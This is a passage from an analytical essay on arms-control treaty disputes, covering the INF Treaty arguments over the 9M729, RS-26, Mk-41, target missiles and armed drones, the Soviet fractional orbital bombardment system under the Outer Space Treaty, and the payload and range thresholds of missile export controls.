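More evidence came from the war in Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites Ukrainian officials who said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, and that one missile had flown more than 1,200 km on October 5. Reuters reviewed pictures of debris from an attack that day on Lapaiivka, a village more than 600 km from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729, and Lewis judged that the engine and other parts matched what he would expect of the missile.

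Those distances are hard to reconcile with a maximum range of 480 km. Russia could have given the missile a larger fuel tank after the treaty ended in 2019, so the attack does not prove what the earlier version could do. But given the attack and Hoffmann's estimate, the American charge about range is very probably right. The missile's exact range is less certain. *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 2,500 km, but takes that number from a US Air Force report whose corrected edition no longer listed the ground-launched version.

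### One long flight by the RS-26

The ballistic missile rule had a weakness at its upper limit. Once a missile had flown more than 5,500 km, it counted as an ICBM, which the INF Treaty did not cover. In 1988 US senators asked whether the Soviets could build a new missile like the SS-20, fly it past 5,500 km and then test it at shorter distances. Maynard Glitman, who had led the American negotiators, told them that a single long flight would exempt the missile from the treaty.

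The State Department then qualified his answer in a letter. It wrote that the missile might still fall under the ban if the long flight used a different configuration from the later ones, such as different rocket stages or warheads. It did not say in the letter whether the Soviets agreed.

Some people thought the gap mattered little because existing ICBMs could already hit Europe. Defence secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that the treaty did not stop the Soviets from retargeting their ICBMs, and that the United States could retarget its own. ICBMs were also subject to negotiated limits, so a country that used them against regional targets would have fewer for other purposes.

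Russia's RS-26 very nearly matched the case the senators had described. Its first test failed in September 2011. In May 2012 it flew about 5,800 km with one light warhead, according to CSIS's *RS-26 Rubezh*, and all its later tests covered medium distances. The next test, in October 2012, covered about 2,000 km with a heavier payload. Under the ballistic missile rule, the May flight made the RS-26 an ICBM by about 300 km, so it came under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range weapons, instead of the INF Treaty.

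Critics thought Russia had arranged the long flight to get around the ban. An unnamed US official told a reporter in 2013 that American intelligence considered the RS-26 an intermediate-range missile that Russia had classified as an ICBM. *Russia's November 21 Missile Attack on Dnipro*, from the University of Nebraska research institute NSRI, says the long flight was "presumably to qualify the system as an ICBM".

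Kristensen defended the Russian classification in the Federation of American Scientists' *Russian Missile Test Creates Confusion and Opposition in Washington*. He noted that countries sometimes test long-range missiles over short distances. The US Navy had flown a Trident II only 2,200 km, although its range was well over 7,400 km, and nobody called it an intermediate-range missile. Russia also had a reason to use the shorter route, which ended at Sary-Shagan, where it tests missile defences. It had flown an SS-25 there in June 2012 to study how warheads could get past such defences.

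These are good explanations for the short flights, but the critics' best evidence was the long flight. The Trident could fly far beyond 5,500 km, while the RS-26 had passed that distance only narrowly and with a light load, and might not have reached it with several warheads. If Russia did change the payload between tests, the United States had grounds under the State Department's letter to call the missile a violation. It never did, and its 2018 compliance report referred to the missile as the "RS-26 ICBM".

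The negotiators could have closed this gap by specifying a payload, as the START I negotiators later did for heavy bombers. Under a similar rule for ballistic missiles, a flight with one light warhead would not have counted unless the missile could also carry the standard payload that far.

Later events gave the critics some support. In November 2024 Russia struck a factory in Dnipro, Ukraine, with a new missile, the Oreshnik, which the US government said Russia had developed from the RS-26. According to *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025), the Oreshnik probably has a range of about 3,500 km when carrying several warheads. The RS-26 design was evidently a good starting point for an intermediate-range missile. This doesn't prove that Russia planned one in 2012, since it could have adapted the design after the treaty ended.

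### The end of the treaty and the moratorium

President Donald Trump announced on October 20, 2018, that the United States would leave the INF Treaty. He cited the Russian violation and China, which had never joined and was building missiles in the banned range. On December 4, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. NATO endorsed the American finding the same day, according to a UK Parliament briefing. The United States gave formal notice on February 2, 2019, both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty lapsed on August 2.

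The 9M729 was probably not the only reason the United States left the treaty. The Diplomat put more weight on John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, who was hostile to arms control agreements in general. But the dispute over the missile gave the administration a legal argument for leaving and made it much easier for American allies to support the decision.

After the American withdrawal, Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy missiles of this class in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost immediately because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. By 2019 American officials had counted four battalions equipped with it. In October 2020 Putin offered inspections to show that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, in exchange for inspections of American missile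 defence sites in Romania and Poland.

Russia ended its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles on August 4, 2025. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that the foreign ministry blamed American deployments, including exercises in the Philippines and Australia with the Typhon, a ground-based launcher for Tomahawks. The ministry also complained about the new American Precision Strike Missile.

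Analysts disagree about whether the moratorium was ever real. Hoffmann considered it propaganda, since Russia was fielding the 9M729 all along. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, saw some substance in it, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine*. He noted that Russia began using the 9M729 regularly on August 21, 17 days after the announcement. The timing suggests that Russia had been holding the missile back from combat, although Ukraine also recorded two launches in 2022. It is weaker evidence that Russia had limited deployment, as Putin had promised.

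Both countries have since put missiles of this class abroad. The US Army sent its Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon overseas for the first time in July 2025, to Australia, and Germany asked to buy Typhon launchers the same month. In December 2025, Lewis and two colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus as a likely base for Russia's Oreshnik. Ukraine's intelligence chief said in September 2026 that units of a Russian brigade with the missile were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, also described the Oreshnik as stationed there (*В Белоруссии рассказали, что защищает "Орешник"*, 2026).

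Ukrainian military intelligence expects Russia to test a new ballistic missile with a range of 800 km, perhaps in strikes on western Ukraine (Heins, 2026, *Russia plans to test new ballistic missile with 800-kilometer range*). A single test at that distance would have brought the missile under the INF Treaty's ban.

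## Launchers, target missiles and drones under the INF Treaty

While the United States accused Russia over the 9M729, Russia accused the United States of breaking the INF Treaty with a missile-defence launcher, the rockets used as targets in missile-defence tests, and armed drones. The two governments disagreed about whether an object counts as a banned weapon if it looks and performs like one but its owner uses it for something else. Range was hardly in dispute.

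Russia objected to the target missiles in 1999 and to armed drones in the early 2000s, according to the Russian Embassy in Singapore's *Press release on the INF Treaty* (2019). The United States did not raise its own complaints until 2013. On February 7, 2019, five days after the American notice of withdrawal, Russia's Defence Ministry proposed that the United States eliminate the disputed launchers, target missiles and drones, according to TASS's *US missiles and drones violating INF Treaty according to Moscow* (2019). The American mission to NATO replied the next day that the United States was in "full compliance", Radio Farda reported.

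### The Mk-41 launcher

The Mk-41 is a block of vertical cells that many American warships carry below deck. The Navy uses it to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and interceptors such as the SM-3, which destroys ballistic missiles in space. The INF Treaty did not restrict either use at sea. The United States then installed Mk-41 launchers on land as part of a missile-defence system called Aegis Ashore. A site in Romania became operational in May 2016, and one in Poland followed later. Each site was meant to hold 24 SM-3s, according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*.

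The treaty banned launchers as well as missiles. It defined a launcher for ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs) as a fixed launcher or a mobile land-based one "for launching a GLCM". The Congressional Research Service calls the treaty's definitions of missiles and launchers "somewhat circular". A missile is ground-launched if it comes from a ground-based launcher, and a launcher is a GLCM launcher if it fires a ground-launched missile.

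Russia argued that because the Mk-41 could fire Tomahawks, moving it onto land made it a GLCM launcher. In Russia's view, the United States was rebuilding the ground-launched Tomahawk system that it had destroyed under the treaty. Russia also said that the American military and the system's developers had called the land and sea versions of the Mk-41 "almost identical".

The United States argued that the Mk-41 had never launched a GLCM, because nobody had fired a Tomahawk from one on land. The treaty's type rules for launchers support this argument, because they depend on whether a launcher of that type has been tested with a GLCM, or has "contained or launched" one. The United States also said that the land version could not fire a Tomahawk. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, said it lacked the necessary software, fire control hardware and support equipment. Some reports said that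 its electronics were different too.

Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, cited another provision of the treaty in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014). It exempted ballistic missiles developed and tested "solely" to intercept objects above the Earth's surface. The exemption clearly covers the SM-3, but it doesn't settle the status of a launcher that might also hold a Tomahawk.

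The American reading is stronger on the text, because the treaty required a link to a ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM), not just any cruise missile. But the lack of a test was not a complete defence. The treaty banned the production of GLCM launchers, and a land-based launcher fully equipped to fire a Tomahawk would arguably be "for launching a GLCM" even before its first shot. The American case depended heavily on the claim that the launchers lacked the necessary software and hardware, which satellites could not check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday's US Missile Launch Explained* says Russia had to rely "solely on an American promise".

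The negotiators had been more careful with the SS-25, a permitted ICBM whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. They allowed each side to produce one stage that resembled a banned one, provided the two were not interchangeable. American inspectors could watch the gates of the plant at Votkinsk, where the Soviets had assembled both missiles. For up to three years, the Soviets also had to open the roofs of SS-25 garages on request, up to six times a year, so that satellites could see inside. The treaty had no similar arrangement for the Mk-41, and it did not require a visible difference between the land and sea versions. In January 2019 the United States turned down Russia's offer of mutual demonstrations.

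On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty lapsed, the Pentagon launched a conventional cruise missile from a mobile ground launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. It flew more than 500 km, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). A Pentagon spokesperson told Jane's that the missile was a Tomahawk variant and the launcher an Mk-41.

The test proved that a land-based Mk-41 could fire a Tomahawk. It did not prove an earlier violation, because the United States had not done this while the treaty was in force, and it did not show that the launchers in Romania had the equipment to do it. But it made the Russian concern more credible, since the United States had evidently not needed a new launcher. The War Zone's *Let's Talk About the Post-INF Treaty U.S. Test of a Ground-Launched Tomahawk* considered reusing the Mk-41 much easier than designing a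 new launcher.

If the Pentagon had held the test three weeks earlier, the launch would have broken the treaty. The type rule would also have covered the Aegis Ashore launchers, unless the United States could show that they were a different type. Liang notes that the US Army has since adopted a variant of the Mk-41 for its Typhon launcher.

### Target missiles

The United States tests interceptors against targets that fly like enemy missiles. One such target, the Hera, dates from the 1990s. It uses the second and third stages of the retired Minuteman II ICBM and, according to TASS, guidance equipment from the banned Pershing II. TASS says it can fly 1,100 to 1,200 km, well within the range the treaty banned.

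The treaty covered a ground-launched ballistic missile only if it was a "weapon-delivery vehicle", which meant that its owner had flight-tested or deployed that type to deliver weapons. The negotiators also wrote an exemption for research boosters, which they described as rockets that "might otherwise be considered" banned missiles. It had four main conditions:

- the boosters used only existing types of rocket stage, and none from the missiles that the treaty banned by name;
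- they served only for research and development, to test objects other than themselves;
- each side had at most 35 launchers for them;
- those launchers were fixed, above ground and at listed research sites.

Each side had to announce a launch at least ten days ahead, but the other side could not inspect the research sites.

The United States argued that the Hera was lawful because it had never carried a warhead, and so was not a weapon-delivery vehicle, and because it was a research booster. The treaty let each side remove parts such as the Pershing guidance equipment before destroying a missile and reuse them in systems outside the treaty.

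Russia objected that a target missile's flight was no different from a weapon test. The rocket flew its full course and released a payload, which often included manoeuvrable reentry vehicles and decoys. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, gives this objection some support. It included a State Department analysis under which a missile counted as a "weapon-delivery vehicle" if it had flown with a warhead "or simulation thereof". A target that imitates an incoming warhead could fit that description.

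Even so, the American reading is clearly stronger. The exemption allows for research boosters that look and fly like banned missiles, so Russia could not show a violation just by pointing to the resemblance. The United States already held this interpretation in 1988, when the same analysis described the exemption to senators as essential for American research on reentry vehicles and defensive systems.

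Russia would have done better to argue that a particular target broke one of the conditions. The Medium Range Target, first tested in 2005, used Castor-4B engines, and the exemption does not give a date by which a stage had to exist. The Long Range Air Launch Target, also on TASS's list, was a much weaker example. A C-17 transport aircraft releases it in flight, so it is not ground-launched, whatever its purpose.

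Moore argued that Russia had already accepted target launches in New START, because the treaty exempted five converted silos in California from a ban on converting silos. But that clause concerns silos converted to hold interceptors, so it is weak evidence of Russia's view of target missiles.

The exemption limited what the rockets could be used for and the number and type of their launchers. A satellite cannot confirm that a rocket is only for research, but it can help count launchers and check that they are fixed and above ground. The launcher limits would have made it hard to turn research rockets into a useful military force. They did less to address Russia's other worry, that a country also learns how to build intermediate-range missiles from target flights.

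### Armed drones

The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that aerodynamic lift holds up for most of its flight. To fall under the ban, it also had to be ground-launched, deliver weapons and have a banned range. The Predator, an American drone that can carry Hellfire missiles, compares with that definition as follows:

| Part of the definition | The armed Predator | Does it fit? |
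|---|---|---|
| Unmanned | Its pilot controls it from the ground | Yes, since nobody is on board |
| Self-propelled, with lift | It has an engine and wings | Yes |
| Range | More than 1,200 km, according to TASS | Yes |
| Weapon-delivery vehicle | It flies to a target, fires its missiles and returns | Disputed |
| Ground-launched | It takes off from a runway without a separate launcher | Disputed |

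American officials were also unsure whether the treaty allowed armed drones. The US Air Force planned to start flying an armed Predator on November 17, 2000, but suspended the flights while Pentagon lawyers studied the treaty, FlightGlobal reported. Lopez wrote in the same outlet that month that the treaty "effectively restricts" ground-launched armed drones.

The Pentagon approved the tests in December. Its memo, *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000), covered only the current plans and required another review if, for example, the United States wanted to base such aircraft in Europe. The released version omits the legal reasoning. Aerospaceweb's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* says the reviewers decided that the phrase "weapon-delivery vehicle" excluded armed drones, but warned that such aircraft might count as ground-launched cruise missiles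 in the future.

That phrase is a weak basis for the exclusion, because a drone that carries missiles to a target does deliver weapons. The other American arguments have similar problems. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a drone with a remote pilot might not be "unmanned", but the word ordinarily means that nobody is on board. McKeon said that drones were "two-way, reusable systems", while a cruise missile destroys itself when it delivers its warhead. This is a real difference, but the definition does not mention return or reuse. Moore wrote in 2014 that Russia had offered no evidence that any American drone was a weapon-delivery vehicle, although armed Predators had been in combat over Afghanistan since 2001.

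The State Department's 1988 analysis came closer to a good answer. It described a cruise missile as "a missile that is" an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle, which would exclude an aircraft that nobody would normally call a missile. However, the words "a missile that is" do not appear in the treaty's definition. The negotiators used the word "missile" when they defined a ballistic missile, so its absence from the cruise missile definition helps Russia's case.

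The United States could have made a better argument from the rest of the treaty. A cruise missile's range is measured from "the point of launch to the point of impact", and a Predator that returns to its runway has no point of impact. The treaty also regulates launchers in detail, and a drone that takes off like an aeroplane has no launcher. These provisions suggest that the negotiators had one-way weapons in mind.

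On the text, Russia's reading is still slightly stronger, because a definition the negotiators wrote down is a better guide than their general intent. The word "vehicle" favours Russia, while "ground-launched" is the strongest textual support for the United States. But Russia's reading would also have restricted Russia. The embassy said that Russia had not deployed such drones and that research was not a violation, but the treaty also banned production and flight tests. On its own reading, Russia could not lawfully have tested an armed drone with a range of 500 km or more.

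### One long test and every HIMARS

When Russia ended its moratorium in August 2025, it argued that under the old treaty all HIMARS launchers would now be illegal. The argument concerned the Precision Strike Missile, a ballistic missile that the US Army fires from these truck-mounted rocket launchers. The missile's original design limit was 499 km, just short of the banned range, but the Army tested it beyond that distance in October 2021, two years after the treaty ended.

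The argument follows the treaty's rules closely:

1. Because the test record decided a ballistic missile's range, one flight of 500 km or more brought the whole type under the ban.
2. A launcher that had "contained or launched" one of these missiles counted as a launcher for them.
3. Every launcher of the same type counted too, including those that had fired only short-range rockets.

Once a test had taken the missile past the treaty's lower range limit, the treaty would cover every HIMARS launcher if even one had fired that missile 300 km, or merely held it. It would not matter which launcher had fired the long-range test.

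Russia's reading of the text is clearly stronger. The treaty had lapsed, so the United States could reply that it broke no rule, but the lapse does not change what the treaty would have required. The State Department had also applied the same rule to Russia, stating in its compliance reports on the 9M729 missile that the treaty prohibited all launchers of the type used to fire the missile.

The HIMARS case shows a drawback of classifying launchers by physical type. The Army could use nearly all of its launchers for ordinary artillery and still lose the right to keep them because of one missile. A rule based on each launcher's purpose would have let the Army keep them, but Russia could not have checked by satellite which missiles a particular truck was meant to fire.

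## Whether a partial orbit places a weapon in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty has no range limits, lists of launchers or type rules like those of the INF Treaty. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit in a single sentence, and it took effect on October 10, 1967. Twenty-four days later, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told reporters that the Soviet Union was probably testing a missile that would send a nuclear warhead partway around the Earth in a low orbit (McNamara, 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*). He said this did not violate the treaty. Other American officials agreed with his conclusion, but several disliked his reason.

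### How the weapon flew

An ICBM's warhead climbs to a height of about 1,300 km before it falls back to Earth. The Soviet weapon, which the Americans called a fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS), worked differently:

1. Two stages of a large ICBM, the SS-9, put the payload into an orbit only about 160 km up.
2. The payload coasted around the Earth without power, in whatever direction the launch had sent it.
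3. Before it had completed one circuit, a braking rocket fired for about a minute. McNamara put this point roughly 800 km, or three minutes, from the target.
4. The warhead separated and fell the rest of the way, much like an ICBM's.

Because an object in orbit has no maximum range, a FOBS could attack from any direction. The American early-warning radars faced north, so the Soviets could send the weapon the long way around, over the southern hemisphere. The low path would have helped even on the northern route, because a radar on the ground cannot see far below the horizon. The distance at which an object comes into view is roughly

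distance ≈ √(2 × Earth's radius × height).

An object at a height of 160 km comes over the horizon about 1,400 km away, a distance it covers in three minutes if it is in orbit. At 1,300 km, it comes over the horizon about 4,100 km away. *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)* (Hughes, 1967), a State Department intelligence note, estimated the warning time at about four minutes.

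To get this, the Soviets accepted a smaller warhead and poorer accuracy. McNamara estimated a yield of one to three megatons, while Hughes allowed for up to five and expected a typical miss of 3 to 5.5 km. Such a weapon was no use against missiles in hardened silos, but it was good enough for a bomber base, where a few minutes less warning could leave the aircraft still on the ground.

A bomb stationed in space would be another kind of weapon, circling the Earth in peacetime, perhaps for months, until its owner ordered it down.

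### How many tests there were

The counts published or circulated in 1967 look inconsistent. The New York Times reported nine shots in mid-October, Time reported eleven in early November, and Hughes had already reached eleven in August. They covered different periods and different kinds of flight:

| Count | Period | Flights included |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times: 9 | September 1966 to mid-October 1967 | Only those that reached orbit |
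| Time: 11 | September 1966 to early November 1967 | The same nine, plus two later in October |
| Hughes: 11 | December 1965 to August 8, 1967 | Seven that reached orbit, three shorter flights to Kamchatka and a failed launch in March 1967 |

Adding the three shorter flights and the March failure to Time's eleven gives a total of 15 by the day of the press conference. The last two, on October 18 and 28, came after the treaty took effect.

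The purpose of the tests was also uncertain. On October 17 a staff memo to Edward Welsh, who ran the White House's National Aeronautics and Space Council, listed four explanations and concluded that the Soviets were most likely practising landings for spacecraft returning from the Moon, although the radio signals resembled those from warhead tests. McNamara thought they were more likely testing a weapon but said he could not be certain.

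### What a violation would require

In Article IV of the treaty, states promise "not to place in orbit around the earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". They also promise not to put them on the Moon or any other celestial body, or to "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner". A Soviet test would have broken the first promise only if three things were true:

- the payload was in orbit, even though it came down before completing a circuit;
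- a stay of less than an hour and a half counted as "placing" it there;
- it carried a nuclear weapon.

The third condition is the easiest to settle, because the article covers only objects that actually carry nuclear weapons, and nobody had any evidence of a live warhead on these flights. The article also contains no general ban on testing. Its second paragraph forbids weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so the drafters could have written a general ban if they had wanted one. The tests were therefore lawful whatever "in orbit" means.

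The same reasoning applies to missiles on the ground. A state that keeps a FOBS in its silo has not placed anything in orbit, and the treaty does not limit what a state may build or keep on Earth. The meaning of "place in orbit" would matter only if the Soviets launched the weapon with a live warhead, and American officials did not expect them to do that except in a nuclear war.

### McNamara's reason

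McNamara relied on the difference between a full and a fractional orbit, not on the argument about warheads. Late in the press conference, a reporter asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union had an agreement about weapons in space. He replied that the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in "full orbit", and that "this is a fractional orbit, not a full orbit, and therefore not a violation". When a reporter pressed him, he said, "Read the agreement and you will see why it isn't."

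The words "full orbit" do not appear in the agreement. McNamara had also conceded that the Soviets could send the weapon around the Earth several times before bringing it down. He called this unlikely, since it would give the Americans more warning and would break the treaty.

Some later accounts make McNamara's case look stronger than it was. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit* credits him with three reasons, including the lack of a warhead, but the transcript contains only the one about full orbits. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* quotes a longer and better argument as his, but Spurgeon Keeny, a member of the White House staff, drafted that text for possible use in the Senate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* (2005) says Moscow invented the name "fractional" to get around the treaty, but McNamara introduced it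 as an American term, which he called "rather inelegant".

The State Department, which was responsible for interpreting the treaty, learned of the press conference only after it had ended. Marder (1967) reported in the Washington Post article *Orbital Bomb Rationalizing Jolts Officials* that the Pentagon had circulated the prepared statement a week earlier. McNamara's unscripted answers caused the trouble. Several diplomats were surprised that he had volunteered a point they thought the Soviets should have to prove. Arthur Goldberg, who had negotiated the treaty, would not say whether the Soviet system violated it. Senator Henry Jackson, later a leading critic of SALT, called the tests a "good-faith violation", since the treaty was meant to keep such terror weapons out of space. West German officials privately wondered why Washington had announced that the Soviets had not violated the treaty.

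Welsh objected in a memo the day after the press conference. He agreed that a test without a warhead was lawful, but he thought a launch with one would obviously be a violation. In his view, a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down early.

Keeny replied on November 8 that Welsh had made an interesting technical point but had misread the treaty's purpose. His own concern was that McNamara's answer drew a sharp line between partial and full orbits. The Soviet system could clearly make several orbits, and such a line implied that a multiple-orbit test would be a violation even if it carried no warhead. Keeny did not think anyone had worked out what to do if the Soviets flew one, and he advised "soft pedalling this point".

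The government did the opposite. On November 10 the State Department sent all American diplomatic posts a cable drafted in the Pentagon. The cable began with the lack of warheads, but then went further than McNamara had by stating that even a test with a live nuclear warhead would not violate the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

### When an orbit begins

Welsh had the better argument about the word "orbit". Engineers say a satellite is in orbit once it reaches the necessary speed and height, even if it has not yet circled the Earth. The Soviets also announced most of these payloads as Cosmos satellites. If a FOBS's braking rocket fails, its warhead keeps circling until the thin air at that height drags it down, while an ICBM's warhead needs no braking rocket to come down on its first pass. The two test payloads launched in September and November 1966 stayed in orbit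 and then blew up there.

The full-circuit reading predates McNamara's press conference. In October 1963 the two governments were negotiating a United Nations resolution with almost the same wording as the later treaty. A paper by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defined "in orbit" as completing at least one orbit, mainly to keep ballistic missiles out of the ban, and noted that the ban would not cover partial-orbit weapons either. So McNamara did not invent the distinction to excuse the Soviets. But the paper was top secret, so it is weak evidence of what the two governments agreed.

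A full circuit is also hard to define. The test payloads took off eastwards from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and came down at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, about 17 degrees of longitude short of their starting point. But the Earth turns 22 degrees to the east in the 88 minutes that such an orbit takes. Measured against the stars, a payload had therefore gone slightly more than once around since liftoff, or slightly less than once since it entered orbit. Neither McNamara nor the cable specified which measure counted.

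Keeny's draft for the Senate offered a better reason to exclude the weapon. He argued that the article was meant to stop states from keeping nuclear weapons overhead in peacetime as a threat, and that a FOBS, like an ICBM, would carry its warhead into space only in war. The phrase "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner" gives this some support, because it suggests that placing a weapon in orbit is one manner of stationing it, and "station" implies a stay of more than an hour. But the drafters used "place" for orbits and "station" for the rest, and "place" does not normally imply a long stay.

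The three readings give different results for a weapon with a live warhead:

| Weapon | Orbit begins at orbital speed | Orbit needs a full circuit | Only peacetime stationing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| FOBS | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Multiple-orbit weapon launched in war | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Bomb parked in orbit | Banned | Banned | Banned |

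The essay on FOBS and multiple-orbit weapons in The Space Review accepts the last column and concludes that both are lawful. That is consistent, but it means a state could send a warhead around the Earth many times without "placing" it in orbit, which strains the ordinary meaning of the word. On balance, the plain words of the ban cover launching an armed FOBS. The best case for an exception rests on the treaty's purpose, and McNamara's argument that the weapon does not complete a full orbit adds little to it.

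His test did have one practical advantage, because radar can show whether an object has completed an orbit. Radar can also show whether the object has reached orbital speed, but not whether it carries a nuclear warhead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in 1966 that the United States could not verify whether such weapons were in orbit, and *Bombs in orbit* found that American negotiators had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. The Johnson administration accepted this limit on verification because a few hidden bombs would not upset the nuclear balance, and it expected to notice a programme large enough to do so.

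### What Washington gained

By declaring that there was no violation, the administration avoided making a charge it could not prove against a country that had been its treaty partner for less than a month. According to Marder, many specialists thought the administration also wanted to protect the chance of talks on limiting missiles. *Bombs in orbit* gives more weight to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington needed Soviet help to finish. That motive is plausible, although Welsh and Keeny based the arguments in their memos only on the Outer Space Treaty and the evidence.

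The United States had studied a FOBS some years earlier and decided against one, but it stated in the November cable that the treaty would not stop it from building and deploying the weapon if it changed its mind.

The Space Review's essay adds that the decision protected two nuclear-armed American weapons: Spartan, a missile-defence interceptor meant to explode its warhead about 560 km up, and a Thor rocket for destroying satellites. This benefit was probably small. Neither weapon put its warhead into orbit, so both would have been lawful on Welsh's reading too. They would have been unlawful only if the treaty banned nuclear weapons from passing through space at all, which would have outlawed every ICBM as well.

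### Closing the gap by name

The Soviets built 18 silos for the weapon near Tyuratam and activated the first unit in August 1969. A decade later, in Article IX of SALT II (the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), each side promised not to develop, test or deploy systems for placing nuclear weapons into Earth orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles".

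Those four words made it unnecessary to decide when an orbit begins. The rest of the clause closed the other gaps. It covered systems rather than objects that carry nuclear weapons, so an unarmed test was a violation, and it covered development and deployment, so a missile in a silo was a violation too. The word "including" implies that a fractional orbital missile places its warhead in orbit, as Welsh had argued. But the negotiators may only have wanted to remove doubt, and the clause does not show that either government had changed its mind about the Outer Space Treaty.

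The existing silos needed rules of their own. The parties agreed that the general ban did not require anyone to destroy launchers, and then agreed separately on what would happen to these 18:

- the Soviets would destroy or dismantle twelve within eight months of the treaty's entry into force, and would not replace them;
- they could convert the other six into launchers for testing modernised missiles;
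- they would remove and destroy the fractional orbital missiles themselves.

This level of detail was probably needed because the silos stood at a test range, and SALT II did not count test launchers toward its ceiling. Without a special rule, the Soviets could have removed the missiles, relabelled the silos as test launchers and kept all 18 out of the count.

Since SALT II never entered into force, the eight-month period never began. The Soviets started to dismantle the installations in 1982 and took the last missile off duty in February 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The treaty may have contributed to the decision, but by then the Soviets had submarine-launched missiles that could strike with little warning from close to the American coast, so the weapon had lost most of its purpose and they gave up little by complying.

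In START I the two countries repeated the ban with better wording. They promised not to produce, test or deploy systems for placing nuclear weapons into Earth orbit "or a fraction of an Earth orbit". This covers both full and partial orbits without implying that a partial orbit is an orbit.

### After the bans lapsed

Neither ban has applied since START I expired in 2009. New START, which replaced it, did not repeat the ban and expired in February 2026. Article IV is again the main rule on such weapons, with the same gaps it had in 1967.

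Russia was the first to revive the idea in public. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a new heavy ICBM, the Sarmat, with a video in which it attacked by the southern route on what appeared to be an orbital path. A later sequence showed warheads coming down on Florida. The video is not evidence that the Sarmat can do this. The State Department accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with its new weapons but did not allege a breach of Article IV.

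In 2021 China went further and flight-tested a system that combined a partial orbit with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which can steer through the atmosphere after leaving orbit. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft. Frank Kendall, the US Air Force secretary, described the test publicly, and in September 2022 the Defense Policy Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, held a classified meeting on Chinese and Russian work in this area. China was never a party to SALT II or START I, so their bans would not have applied to it even if they had still been in force.

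China belongs to the Outer Space Treaty, but Article IV permits flights without a nuclear warhead and missiles that stay in their silos. If either country launched a nuclear-armed missile, it could cite the American cable of November 1967 in its defence.

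## Trading payload for range in missile export controls

A missile's maximum range depends on its payload, so the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a shared export policy, considers the two together. Its strictest controls, called Category I, cover any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Manufacturers usually advertise one range with one warhead, and several disputes began because those figures fell just below the Category I thresholds.

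### Where the line came from

Speier (1995), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, a first-hand account by a former Pentagon official, traced the payload and range thresholds to a working group that met on June 3, 1983. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. Planners there would want to hit targets well beyond the front line from launchers well behind it, which required a range of about 300 km. The group also proposed an accuracy threshold of 10 km, but the final definition of Category I does not include one.

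Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever their intended use. They can make exceptions on "rare occasions" if the buyer's government gives binding assurances and the seller's government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. The guidelines never allow exports of factories that make Category I systems. Category I also includes major subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets.

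Category II covers less sensitive items, including propellants, navigation equipment and test stands, many of which have civilian uses. It also covers complete rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. Members decide on these exports case by case. *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a guide to this part of the regime, explains why the smaller systems matter. A nuclear warhead has a minimum weight because it needs a critical mass of material, but chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum.

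Members later extended the presumption of denial to missiles of any size that the exporting government judges to be "intended" for delivering weapons of mass destruction (Ozga 1994, *The Nonproliferation Review*). For the largest systems, the presumption applies based on capability alone.

### Why a missile has no single range

The rocket equation gives the speed that a rocket gains from burning its propellant:

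speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout),

where ln is the natural logarithm and burnout is the moment the propellant runs out. The payload is part of both masses, but it makes up a larger share of the mass at burnout. A lighter payload therefore raises the ratio between them, and the missile ends up going faster.

Take an invented missile with one stage. It holds 3,000 kg of propellant, its body and engine weigh 1,000 kg, and its exhaust leaves at 2,300 metres per second. Gravity and air resistance cost it 600 metres per second on the way up. The manufacturer advertises it with an 800 kg warhead, and its range follows in four steps:

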